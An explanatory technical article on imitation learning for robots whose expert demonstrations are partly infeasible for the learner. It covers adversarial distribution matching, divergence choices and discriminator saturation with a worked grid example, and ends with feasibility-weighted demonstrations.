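# Imitation learning when the expert's states are out of the learner's reach

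## What it means for a demonstration to be out of the learner's reach

Imitation learning trains one agent, the learner, to perform a task from recordings of another agent, the expert, that already performs it well. Each recording is called a demonstration. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify with a numerical reward, which is common in robotics. Many of the standard methods assume that the learner could, in principle, do exactly what the expert did. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) states this assumption as two conditions: the two agents must have the same actions available, and the same action in the same state must lead to the same next states with the same probabilities.

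That assumption fails in ordinary situations. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, give the example of a self-driving car whose gear transmission differs slightly from that of the car used to record the demonstrations. Wear and manufacturing faults can also give two robots of the same model different link lengths, as Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*. The gap is wider when the expert is a person. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, describe the growing use of interfaces that record a person's hand movements with no robot present, so the recordings can include motions the robot cannot make.

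### States, policies and distributions

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position of a robot's gripper. In each state the agent picks an action, and the dynamics, written p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. The dynamics are deterministic if one next state always has probability 1. A policy, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

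An agent that follows a fixed policy spends a certain share of its time in each state. These shares make up its state distribution, ρ(s). Most papers give early steps somewhat more weight through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s). Multiplying by the policy gives the state-action distribution, ρ(s, a) = ρ(s) π(a | s). The state-transition distribution counts steps from one state to the next, whatever action produced them:

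ρ(s, s′) = Σₐ p(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a).

The state distribution alone can miss the direction and speed of movement. In *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of the field, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues imagine an expert that circles clockwise and a learner that circles counterclockwise. Both spend the same share of time at every point. Liu and colleagues observe that 100 fast cycles and 10 slow ones, run in the same time span, give roughly the same state distribution. The state-transition distribution distinguishes the behaviors in both examples because it records where each step leads.

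No agent is free to choose any distribution it likes. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Ho and Ermon use a standard set of constraints that every attainable state-action distribution satisfies. In normalised form, for each state s,

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ p(s | u, a) ρ(u, a),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum runs over all previous states u and actions a. The weight on a state must come from runs that start there or from steps that lead there. The expert's distribution satisfies these equations with the expert's dynamics in the place of p. Once the learner's dynamics take that place, the same distribution may violate them, and then no policy of the learner can produce it.

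### From a discriminator to a reward

Distribution matching means training a policy until one of these distributions is close to the expert's. The best-known method, Ho and Ermon's GAIL, alternates between two updates. First, the learner runs its current policy, and a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. Then a reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using a reward computed from the discriminator's output that is higher for pairs resembling the expert's. The cycle repeats with fresh data.

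Burnwal and colleagues show why training the learner against a discriminator brings its distribution closer to the expert's. If the discriminator's output is the probability that a pair came from the expert, a perfect discriminator returns c = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_L), where ρ_E and ρ_L are the pair's shares in the expert's and the learner's data. Then log c − log(1 − c) equals log(ρ_E / ρ_L), which can serve as the reward. Suppose a pair makes up 6% of the expert's data and 2% of the learner's. The discriminator returns 0.75 and the reward is log 3, about 1.1, so the learner is rewarded for producing that pair more often. The reward is about −1.1 if the percentages are swapped and zero if they are equal. In practice the discriminator is never perfect, because training alternates between updating it and updating the policy.

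GAIfO (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018, *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*) keeps this loop but feeds the discriminator pairs of consecutive states, (s, s′), and so matches state-transition distributions. Torabi and colleagues train the discriminator's output D towards 0 for the expert and 1 for the learner, with −log D as the reward. Takebayashi and colleagues reverse the labels and use −log(1 − D), which is equivalent.

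GAIfO does not need a record of the expert's actions, so it suits demonstrations captured on video or with hand-held recording devices. Gangwani and Peng argue that when the two agents' bodies differ, the expert's actions would be of little use even if recorded, because the same action takes the learner to a different state. If the agents have different sets of actions, copying may not even be defined. Torabi and colleagues therefore aim for the same effect on the environment rather than the same action. This removes only part of the dependence on shared dynamics, because the learner must still be able to produce the expert's state transitions, and Burnwal and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed when the dynamics differ.

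### What the expert and the learner still share

Research on this problem usually allows the expert and the learner to differ in their actions and dynamics, but assumes that everything else is the same. In *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, for example, Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021) assume that the two share a state space, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor.

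When the expert and the learner share a state space, a demonstrated state can describe the learner's situation too, even if the learner cannot reach that state. Two arms with different joints can share a state space if the state is the position of the gripper. A wheeled robot that learns from a legged one may not share its state space, and engineers must then translate one robot's states into the other's, which is a separate problem. Shared starting states guarantee that the learner can at least begin where a demonstration begins.

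The shared reward, R(s, s′), depends on an agent's current and next states and not on its actions, so a given step earns both agents the same reward. Their best behaviour can still differ. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (Cao and Sadigh, 2021) compares three cars that must drive around an obstacle to a goal as fast as possible. One can turn freely, one can turn only at right angles and one cannot turn at all. Under the same reward, each car has a different best route, and the freely turning car's route earns the most. A demonstration can therefore be the best possible for the expert but of no use to the learner.

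### The test for a single step

Cao and colleagues define feasibility one step at a time. Under deterministic dynamics, a demonstrated step from s to s′ is feasible if the learner has an action a with p(s′ | s, a) = 1, where p is the learner's own transition probability. Under random dynamics, the learner only needs an action with p(s′ | s, a) > 0. The action need not resemble the expert's. If no action meets the condition, the step is called an infeasible transition.

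For deterministic dynamics, this criterion gives a definite yes or no but ignores the size of the miss, so a step fails whether the learner would miss by a millimetre or a metre. For random dynamics, the criterion is very weak, because a step passes even if it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. If Gaussian noise disturbs every coordinate of the next state, and p is read as a probability density, every step passes. Cao and colleagues therefore use a graded measure for the random case, the expected distance between the state the learner lands in and the state the expert reached, although all their experiments use deterministic dynamics.

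The test is also hard to carry out as written. Cao and Sadigh note that the transition probabilities are usually unknown in robotics, and that even with a simulator, each step would require searching a large space of actions. Practical methods estimate a feasibility score instead.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Papers often describe all of these situations as "different dynamics", but a demonstration can be out of reach in three distinct ways.

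Some of the expert's states may be unreachable, meaning that the learner cannot enter them under any policy. Cao and colleagues built such a case with a Franka Panda robot arm that has to put a book on the empty part of a shelf without hitting the books already there. With all seven joints active, the arm moves freely in three dimensions and can go around those books. The learner has only three active joints and moves in a single plane. Of the 48 demonstrations, 43 came from the seven-joint arm. The paths around the books leave the learner's plane, so it has to learn from the paths that pass over them.

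Unreachable states can cause most of a learner's failures. In one experiment in *To Follow or not to Follow*, a 2019 paper on selective imitation, a Sawyer robot arm pursued the demonstrated states strictly in order. Of its 300 failures, 289 came from choosing a state in which the block lay outside the arm's range. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use the term "misspecification error" for the loss that remains when the learner has no policy equal to the expert's. They stress that neither a better algorithm nor more computation reduces it.

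A learner may be able to reach every state in a demonstration but be unable to make the expert's transitions between them. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) illustrates this with a grid on which the expert moves diagonally from the bottom-left cell to the top-right one, while the learner can move only horizontally and vertically. On a five-by-five grid, the expert visits five cells in four steps, none of which the learner can take. The learner can still visit the same five cells in the same order, but it needs eight steps and must pass through four cells that the expert never entered.

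If a demonstration begins in a shared starting state and later enters an unreachable state, it must contain at least one infeasible transition. Otherwise, some sequence of actions could take the learner through the whole demonstration. The grid shows that a demonstration can also contain an infeasible transition without entering an unreachable state.

**Feasible transitions in unattainable proportions.** Liu and colleagues describe a slow robot that learns to cross a maze from a fast one. The slow robot cannot copy the fast robot's actions, but the route is still worth knowing. To see how the proportions can be wrong while every step is feasible, record the maze as a set of cells, and suppose that the slow robot's command to advance moves it to the next cell with probability 1/3 and otherwise leaves it in place. Each step of the expert passes the test, since 1/3 is greater than zero. But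 the definition of the state-transition distribution implies a ceiling,

ρ(s, s′) ≤ ρ(s) × maxₐ p(s′ | s, a),

so at most a third of the steps that the slow robot takes from any cell can lead onward. For the expert the figure is all of them.

The share of time spent in each cell may also differ from the expert's. If the robot is equally slow everywhere, it spends three steps in each cell instead of one, and each cell's share is unchanged (ignoring discounting). But if it is slow only at corners, and two of the route's ten cells are corners, it needs 14 steps on average and spends six of them in corners. That is 43% of its time, compared with 20% for the expert. The learner could restore the 20% by slowing down on the straight parts, but this would move its state-transition distribution even further from the expert's.

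This kind of mismatch occurs only if the learner's dynamics involve chance or the recorded state omits something, such as how far the robot has advanced within a cell. If the dynamics are deterministic and the recorded state is complete, a learner that can reproduce every expert step and starts from the same states can also take those steps in the same proportions as the expert.

A demonstration is not automatically out of reach when the learner is slower than the expert. Whether a speed difference makes the demonstrated transitions infeasible or only changes how often each one occurs depends on how finely the state is recorded and how long a time step lasts. Takebayashi and colleagues test a simulated point that travels eight metres with a horizontal speed limit of 3.9 metres per second. Some demonstrations keep within the point's limits, and others follow nearly the same path too fast.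 If the time step were a tenth of a second, the point could advance at most 0.39 metres per step, so a demonstrated advance of 0.5 metres would be an infeasible transition between two reachable positions.

### Why a trajectory can fail when most of its steps pass

A trajectory, the full sequence of states in one demonstration, is feasible only if every step in it is feasible. Suppose only the tenth step of a 50-step demonstration is infeasible. A check that places the learner in each demonstrated state in turn would pass 98% of the steps. But a learner that sets out from the starting state is in a different state from the expert after step ten, so it is not in the states where steps 11 to 50 begin.

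Whether the learner can recover after a break depends on the kind of mismatch. On the grid, it can rejoin the expert's path one move later. If every state beyond the break is unreachable, the learner can't get to any of the remaining 40 steps, even though each one passes. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get to the halfway point. When designing their feasibility score, Cao and colleagues considered starting the learner from every demonstrated state, but rejected the idea because the learner can never reach some of those states. They also chose not to score each step of a run separately, because a learner that has drifted from the demonstration tends to drift further, which would make later steps look worse than they are.

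When the dynamics are random, a learner can fail in practice to reproduce a trajectory even if every step is feasible. If its best action reproduces each step of a 50-step trajectory with probability 0.95, independently of the other steps, it completes the whole trajectory in about 8% of its attempts.

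## How distribution matching fails when the target is unreachable

Each policy the learner can follow produces one state distribution. The flow equations of the previous section, which *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) calls the Bellman flow constraint, determine the set of distributions the learner can produce. When the expert's dynamics differ from the learner's, the expert's distribution may lie outside this set.

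Exact matching has no solution when no policy available to the learner can produce the expert's distribution. Gangwani and colleagues, for example, write the aim of GAIfO as a constrained problem: find the most random policy whose state-transition distribution equals the expert's. Practical methods avoid this problem because they don't require equality. Ho and Ermon replaced that requirement with a penalty on the difference, for a reason unrelated to dynamics. A finite set of demonstrations leaves out most state-action pairs in a large environment, and exact matching would forbid the learner to visit any of them. With a penalty, training can still aim for the attainable distribution with the smallest penalty when the target is out of reach. Which distribution that is depends on how the penalty measures the difference.

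### Four ways to measure the gap

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has two versions, because its value changes when the two distributions swap places. With ρ_E for the expert, ρ_L for the learner and natural logarithms throughout,

forward KL = Σ ρ_E(s) log [ρ_E(s) / ρ_L(s)],

reverse KL = Σ ρ_L(s) log [ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s)].

Forward KL weights each state by how often the expert visits it, and reverse KL by how often the learner does. *f-GAIL* (2020) traces differences between learned policies to this choice of weights. If the expert visits a state that the learner cannot enter, the learner's state distribution ρ_L is zero there under every policy it can follow. Forward KL is then infinite for all of these policies, so it cannot rank them.

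A state that the expert visits but the learner cannot reach adds nothing to the reverse KL, because its weight ρ_L is zero. But reverse KL is infinite if the learner visits a state that the expert never visited. Suppose the expert uses two separate routes equally often and the learner can follow only one. If the learner always takes that route at the expert's pace, its reverse KL is log 2, about 0.69. Reverse KL therefore suits a learner that can follow at least one demonstration in full, but it is infinite for a learner that has to leave the demonstrated states to get around an obstacle.

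Researchers usually recommend reverse KL for a different reason. According to *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019), forward KL and Jensen-Shannon lead to policies that interpolate between several demonstrated behaviours, whereas reverse KL leads to policies that reproduce only some of them. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that such averaging can be dangerous. If half the demonstrations pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the average path hits the tree.

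The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (ρ_E + ρ_L) / 2:

JS = ½ Σ ρ_E(s) log [ρ_E(s) / m(s)] + ½ Σ ρ_L(s) log [ρ_L(s) / m(s)].

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero for identical distributions and never exceeds log 2. Apart from a term that favours random policies, GAIL minimises the divergence between the learner's and expert's distributions of state-action pairs, and GAIfO does the same for state transitions. A state s that only the expert visits adds ½ ρ_E(s) log 2, where ρ_E(s) is the expert's probability of being in s, wherever the learner spends its time instead. A learner that gets close to such states without reaching them is therefore penalised as much as one that stays far away.

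The Wasserstein distance does take distance into account. Picture the learner's distribution as piles of earth and the expert's as the piles that someone wants. A transport plan γ(s, u) states how much to move from s to u, and

Wasserstein = min over all plans γ of Σ γ(s, u) d(s, u),

where d is the distance between two states. An unreachable state still adds a cost, but the cost shrinks as the learner gets closer to it. The result depends on d, which the engineer has to choose.

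### The ditch example

A small grid world shows how these measures rank two policies. The expert starts at cell (0,0) and jumps over a ditch to the goal at (3,0). It spends a quarter of its time in each of (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), and is in the air at (2,0). The learner cannot jump and cannot enter the ditch, which covers (2,0) and (2,1). In each of its eight time steps, it can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is.

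Policy W walks to the edge and waits there, so it spends 1/8 of its time at (0,0) and 7/8 at (1,0). Policy D takes a detour through (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,2), (3,1) and (3,0). It spends 1/8 of its time in each cell and reaches the goal on the last step.

| Measure | W: wait at the edge | D: detour to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 1.01 | infinite |
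| Jensen-Shannon | 0.276 | 0.335 |
| Wasserstein, city-block distance | 0.875 | 1.25 |

The Wasserstein figures can be checked by hand by counting probability in eighths, which gives the expert two units in each of its four cells. W has one unit at (0,0) and seven at (1,0). Of those seven, two stay, one moves back to (0,0), two move one cell to (2,0) and two move two cells to (3,0). The total is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 moves, so the distance is 7/8 = 0.875. For D, bringing every unit down to the bottom row takes eight moves, and two sideways moves complete the match, so the distance is 10/8 = 1.25.

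The reverse KL of W is ⅛ log ½ + ⅞ log 3.5, or 1.01. For D it is infinite because five of its eight cells lie off the expert's path. D visits three of the expert's four cells and W visits only two, which lowers D's Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the five extra cells still push it above W's. Whenever a divergence is finite for at least one of the two policies, it is lower for W, which never reaches the goal.

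This comparison covers only two policies, so it does not show that W is the learner's best choice. W would score better on all three finite measures if it stayed at the start for one more step, though it still would not cross the ditch. It would then spend 2/8 of its time at (0,0) and 6/8 at (1,0), which would lower the Wasserstein distance to 0.75, Jensen-Shannon to 0.239 and reverse KL to 0.82.

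The ranking also depends on when the recording stops. Suppose the expert rests at the goal until eight steps have passed, so that it spends 5/8 of its time there. Jensen-Shannon is now 0.351 for the detour and 0.418 for waiting, so the detour now ranks ahead of waiting. The Wasserstein distance is still lower for waiting, at 1.375 compared with 1.5 for the detour.

Matching state transitions does not distinguish the two policies. The expert takes three steps. W and D each take seven, of which only the first, from (0,0) to (1,0), is also one of the expert's. The other six count equally as mismatches whether or not they lead to the goal, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert is 0.548 for both policies. When the expert's transitions are infeasible, Burnwal and colleagues mention matching the state distribution instead, but warn that this does not guarantee similar behaviour. In the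 original ditch example, matching the state distribution favours waiting.

### Discriminators that separate the data perfectly

The tie between W and D is a mild case of a general problem that Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) analysed for image generation in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. GAIL uses the same setup, with the policy as the generator.

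Their first theorem concerns two distributions whose samples are always at least some distance δ > 0 from each other. If each set of possible samples is widened by a margin of δ/3, the widened sets still do not touch, so a smooth discriminator can equal 1 everywhere in the first and 0 everywhere in the second. This discriminator makes no errors, but its slope is zero at every sample, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve. A second theorem extends the result to sets that intersect, as long as both are surfaces of lower dimension than the space around them and do not line up exactly. In that case the Jensen-Shannon divergence equals log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, even if the surfaces are arbitrarily close together.

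Arjovsky and Bottou also tested this by training three image generators, for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, then freezing each one and training a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates, even against the best generator. The gradient available to the generator shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 updates.

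The argument applies to imitation with one change, because a GAN sends gradients through the discriminator into the generator, while the policy in GAIL receives only a number for each step. A flat discriminator harms the policy by making that number the same everywhere. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) write that a perfect discriminator in adversarial imitation gives low predictions for everything the policy does, and the reward becomes zero or constant.

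When the expert and the learner have the same dynamics, the learner's data can in principle come to overlap with the expert's. This may be impossible if the learner can't make the expert's transitions. On the grid where only the expert can move diagonally, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the state-transition distributions is log 2 for every learner policy, good or bad. Gangwani and colleagues point out that a discriminator with enough capacity could reach perfect accuracy here and stop giving informative rewards. They encountered a similar problem when they scored the learner's steps by their log-probability under the expert. If no policy can reproduce the expert's steps, the best attainable score is minus infinity.

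### What the reward formula does with a saturated discriminator

If every step earns the same reward, a policy can change its total reward only by changing the number of steps. The sign of the reward then determines whether the learner prolongs or shortens the episode, and that sign depends on how the engineer converts the discriminator's output into a reward.

Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample came from the expert. The table gives the values of three common formulas when the discriminator cannot tell the agents apart (D = 0.5) and when it assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the learner (D = 0.001).

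| Reward | At D = 0.5 | At D = 0.001 | What the policy update reduces, if the discriminator is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 0.001 | Jensen-Shannon |
| log D | −0.69 | −6.9 | reverse KL minus twice Jensen-Shannon |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | −6.9 | reverse KL |

The reward −log(1 − D) is almost zero when the discriminator saturates near D = 0. If one action raises D from 0.001 to 0.002, the reward rises by only 0.001. Scaling up the rewards would enlarge this difference, but also the discriminator's errors by the same factor.

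With log D, the same improvement raises the reward by 0.69, so the reward still carries some information. But every step has a reward of about −6.9, so a learner that keeps going for 100 steps collects about −690, while one that falls over after ten collects −69. Unless the training code penalizes ending the episode early, falling over is the better policy. Arjovsky and Bottou derived the log D entry in the table's last column, and its minus sign means that part of each update pushes the two distributions apart.

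In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward −log(1 − D) was the same positive constant at every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, the learner scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It had seen no demonstrations, yet it outscored a policy trained to copy the expert's recorded actions. A respectable score on this kind of task is therefore weak evidence that a learner has imitated the expert.

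The same bonus does harm when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy takes the same route but goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal. An optimal discriminator between the two policies outputs 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With −log(1 − D), the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the loop. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, a learner with this reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

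Their remedy is to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and to have the discriminator learn a reward for being there. This can make a large difference in the ditch example if the time limit is long enough. Over 100 steps, the expert would spend 96 in the absorbing state and the detouring learner 92, while the waiting learner would never enter it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert would then be clearly lower for the detour. With the original limit of eight steps, it would still be slightly lower for waiting, at 0.418 compared with 0.433 for the detour.

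The absorbing state does not make an infeasible transition feasible. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that the log D − log(1 − D) reward is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the untrained policy from the expert, and that learners often end episodes early as a result. If the expert's transitions are infeasible, the discriminator may continue to distinguish the two easily throughout training.

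### Collapse onto the easy part of a demonstration

An informative reward can also lead a learner to the wrong behaviour. Suppose we train a discriminator on the states of the detouring learner in the original ditch example. At the three cells the learner shares with the expert, the discriminator's optimal output D is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125) = 2/3, so the reward −log(1 − D) is 1.10. At the other five cells the reward is zero. The detour's total reward is 3.3. Waiting in the first two cells for eight steps would give 8.8, so the next policy update pushes the learner away from a route that reaches the goal.

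Once the learner waits at the edge, the discriminator adapts, lowering its output there to 0.22 and the reward to 0.25. The reward at the goal is now very high, because only the expert's data contain the goal, but a learner that stays at the edge never collects it. To find the goal, the learner would have to explore through five cells that neither agent visits, where the training data don't determine the reward.

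Mode collapse occurs when a GAN's generator produces only a few kinds of output. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) includes mode collapse and discriminator saturation among the main weaknesses of adversarial imitation. In imitation, mode collapse means that the policy settles on a narrow set of movements that reliably fool the discriminator and drops the rest. The survey lists several countermeasures, such as giving both the policy and the discriminator a code for the current target movement.

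Those countermeasures assume that the learner could perform the missing movements. When it cannot, dropping them may reduce the chosen divergence. The waiting learner W has a lower Jensen-Shannon divergence than the detouring learner D, so a better optimiser or a better-trained discriminator would not make the learner detour. An engineer who sees a learner stop halfway through a task should therefore check whether the next demonstrated step is feasible before tuning the training procedure.

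### Pressing towards an impossible state

The waiting learner's discriminator also assigns a very high reward to (2,0), the cell above the ditch. The learner never enters that cell, so its data never lower the reward. A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the high reward can spread to nearby states. The learner then has a lasting incentive to get as close to the cell as possible and to keep trying to reach it.

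In the grid world, a failed attempt does no harm. A learner that walks into the ditch's edge stays at (1,0), so it records the same states as a learner that waits. A robot that attempts an impossible motion may fall or damage itself. Takebayashi and colleagues name falls as a likely result of training on motions that the robot cannot make. In their point-mass task, an episode ends as soon as the policy exceeds the point's speed limit, so a policy that copies the fast demonstrations fails. Plain GAIfO reached the goal in 15% of trials when half of the demonstrations were too fast.

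### A Wasserstein critic on hand-guided robot motions

Since Jensen-Shannon takes no account of distance, several researchers have replaced the discriminator with one based on the Wasserstein distance. The replacement relies on a second way to calculate that distance:

Wasserstein = max over f of (average of f over the expert's data − average of f over the learner's data).

The function f, called the critic, may take any value, but it may not change by more than d(s, u) between two states s and u. This slope limit prevents the critic from being flat in two neighboring regions with an abrupt jump between them. For the waiting learner in the ditch example, an optimal critic assigns 1 to (0,0), 0 to (1,0), 1 to (2,0) and 2 to (3,0). The expert's average is 1 and the learner's is 1/8, so the difference is again 0.875. The slope limit also forces the critic to assign at least 1 to (3,1), the cell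 next to the goal, so a learner taking the detour would get a good reward before it reached the goal. The first cell of the detour, (1,1), may have any value from −1 to 1, so the critic could reward or punish starting the detour.

*Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (Li, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2022) tested such a critic on motions that no robot had performed under its own power. A person picked up Solo 8, a small four-legged robot, and carried it through a leap, a wave-like gait, a stand on the hind legs and a backflip. The recordings contain only the linear and angular velocity of the robot's body, its height and the direction of gravity. They contain no joint positions, and nothing ensured that the motors could reproduce the motion.

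The WASABI method gives the critic between 2 and 16 consecutive observations at a time. Longer stretches make it harder for the policy to score well with only one safe fragment of the motion. A gradient penalty keeps the critic smooth by discouraging steep slopes at the demonstrated samples. The penalty only approximates the slope limit that the Wasserstein distance requires, so the critic's scores are not exact Wasserstein distances.

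The critic's scores have no fixed scale, so Li and colleagues rescale the reward to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Difficult motions then receive negative rewards at first, and the policy could avoid them by crashing. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty of 5/(1 − γ) standard deviations when the robot's body hits the ground. At their discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is 500, roughly what the robot would lose if it received an extremely bad reward at every step forever.

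They compared WASABI against a least-squares discriminator, a common remedy for saturation. This discriminator learns to output +1 for the expert and −1 for the learner, and the reward is max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²), where D is now this output, not a probability. Any output of −1 or less earns zero, so once again a discriminator that separates the data well gives all of the learner's attempts the same reward. The table shows how far the resulting motion was from the demonstration after an algorithm aligned the two in time. Lower is better.

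| Task | WASABI | Least-squares | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 131.7 ± 16.4 | 155.3 ± 18.1 | 216.4 |
| Wave | 247.3 ± 11.6 | 230.9 ± 6.0 | 460.2 |
| Stand up | 351.1 ± 88.6 | 678.2 ± 6.7 | 494.4 |
| Backflip | 477.4 ± 56.8 | 813.8 ± 19.8 | 877.7 |

The two methods perform similarly on the leap and the wave, with the least-squares discriminator slightly better on the wave. They differ widely on the harder tasks, where the least-squares learner came only 7% closer to the backflip than a robot that did nothing, and did worse than that robot on the stand-up task. The real Solo 8 performed the backflip at a distance of 504.3. ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, learned it in simulation from the same recordings, at a distance of 572.6 after a fixed correction for its height.

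The comparison does not isolate the effect of the Wasserstein loss. Li and colleagues tuned each method separately for each task, and for the backflip they gave WASABI's critic 16 observations at a time and the least-squares discriminator two. They argue that longer sequences would make an ordinary discriminator even stronger, so the difference in input length is partly a consequence of the method.

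A second experiment suggests that the advantage extends to feasible motions. The demonstrations came from a simulated Solo 8 trained with a hand-written reward, so the learner could reproduce them. With only body movements as input, WASABI scored 0.36 on the hand-written reward for the backflip, and the least-squares discriminator scored 0.12. The policy trained directly on that reward scored 0.77. When the input to the discriminator or critic also included the joints, WASABI's score fell to 0.28 and the least-squares discriminator's to 0.06. Li and colleagues suggest that extra information can make the discriminator too strong.

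The study supports using a Wasserstein critic for motions that seem impossible before training but turn out to be roughly achievable. It provides less evidence about targets that stay out of reach. Li and colleagues did not systematically vary how incompatible the demonstrations were, and they acknowledge that a motion close to the demonstration may not be close to one that is feasible and desirable for the robot. In the ditch example, the edge is two cells from the goal in city-block distance, but the learner needs six moves to get there. Because city-block distance doesn't account for the ditch, waiting scores better than taking the detour.

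### Where plain matching still works

Different dynamics do not always cause these failures. Gangwani and Peng trained GAIfO on simulated walking robots with a single demonstration and then changed the learner's physics. The two-legged Walker2d scored 2,995 with half the gravity, compared with 3,122 under the expert's physics. Doubling the four-legged Ant's density took its score from 3,452 to 3,667, but the same change took HalfCheetah from 5,082 to −234. The size of a physical change therefore predicts the damage poorly, because the damage depends on how the change affects the particular movements in the demonstration.

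Engineers can also weaken the discriminator. A gradient penalty makes its output change gradually between the expert's data and the learner's, so attempts closer to the expert's receive more reward. Kostrikov and colleagues used one to stabilise an ordinary discriminator, and *ADP* (2026) combines one with a least-squares discriminator to train walking humanoids. An information bottleneck limits how much information the discriminator gets about each sample, which makes it harder to separate the expert's data from the learner's perfectly.

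Gangwani and colleagues compared GAIfO with VAIL, a version of GAIL with an information bottleneck, on robots with doubled mass, doubled joint friction or halved gravity. Both methods used a gradient penalty, but GAIfO still learned nothing useful for Walker with doubled mass and was unstable on two of the three HalfCheetah variants. VAIL did better overall and performed well in several cases. But VAIL matched states while GAIfO matched state transitions, so the bottleneck may not explain the whole difference.

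A discriminator that never saturates can still give the learner a poor training signal. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game in which a peg strikes a ball, GAIL's discriminator stayed at 55–60% accuracy and training was stable, yet the learner played badly. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, so it had learned a real pattern, but the scores covered such a narrow range that the policy did not learn to use them. Accuracy close to chance therefore does not prove that the learner resembles the expert.

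Whether distribution matching is a weakness or a strength also depends on the alternative. The older method, tracking a motion frame by frame, ties the learner to the expert's exact pose at each moment. Cheng et al. (2026) argue in *Learning Roller-Skating Motions of Humanoid Robots Based on Adversarial Motion Priors* that this can make a humanoid unstable, because its proportions, joint limits and contact with the ground differ from a person's. Adversarial motion priors instead use a discriminator on short pieces of movement to preserve the demonstrated style without requiring the robot to follow one recording.

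In that approach, a separate task reward usually defines what the robot should achieve, and the discriminator only influences how it moves. In the ditch example, the detour would score higher than W if reaching the goal earned a bonus of more than 0.375, the difference between the two Wasserstein distances. But someone would have to write down what the task is, which imitation learning is often meant to avoid.

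## Weighting demonstrations by how closely the learner can follow them

When the learner can follow only some of many demonstrations, an engineer can still use distribution matching by showing the discriminator the feasible ones more often. This shifts the target distribution toward behavior the learner can reproduce. It requires a feasibility score for each demonstration. The recordings contain only the expert's states, so the score has to come from having the learner try to follow the demonstration.

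### Replaying a demonstration through an inverse dynamics model

Cao and Sadigh first let the learner act at random in a simulator and train an inverse dynamics model on the resulting data. They then put the learner in the first state of a demonstration. At each step, the model predicts an action from the learner's current state and the next demonstrated state, the learner takes that action, and the simulator returns the learner's new state. These states form a second trajectory, which the learner can follow because its own actions produced it.

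The distance F is the average straight-line distance between the paired states of the two trajectories. The feasibility score is 1 if F is below a threshold d_min, 0 if F is above a second threshold d_max, and in between it falls in a straight line:

feasibility = 1 − (F − d_min) / (d_max − d_min).

The lower threshold makes allowance for the model's own mistakes, which accumulate during a replay and push even a feasible demonstration slightly off course.

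In the ditch example, a learner replaying the jump reaches (1,0) and then walks against the edge of the ditch twice. The distances are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so F is 0.75. With thresholds of 0 and 1, the jump scores 0.25 and a demonstration of the detour scores 1.

Some feasible demonstrations are not worth copying, for example those from a half-trained policy. Cao and Sadigh therefore add an optimality score. They assume that someone supplies the return η of each demonstration, meaning its total discounted reward, but not the reward function itself. They compare η with f(s₀), the best return among feasible demonstrations that start close to the same state s₀:

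optimality = exp(−(η − f(s₀))² / 2σ²).

Comparing returns only among demonstrations that start near each other preserves variety. A car that starts one step from its goal gets a higher return than one that starts far away, however well each drives, so weighting by raw returns would exclude nearly all the distant starts. The final weight is the product of the two scores, so a demonstration that scores badly on either gets little weight.

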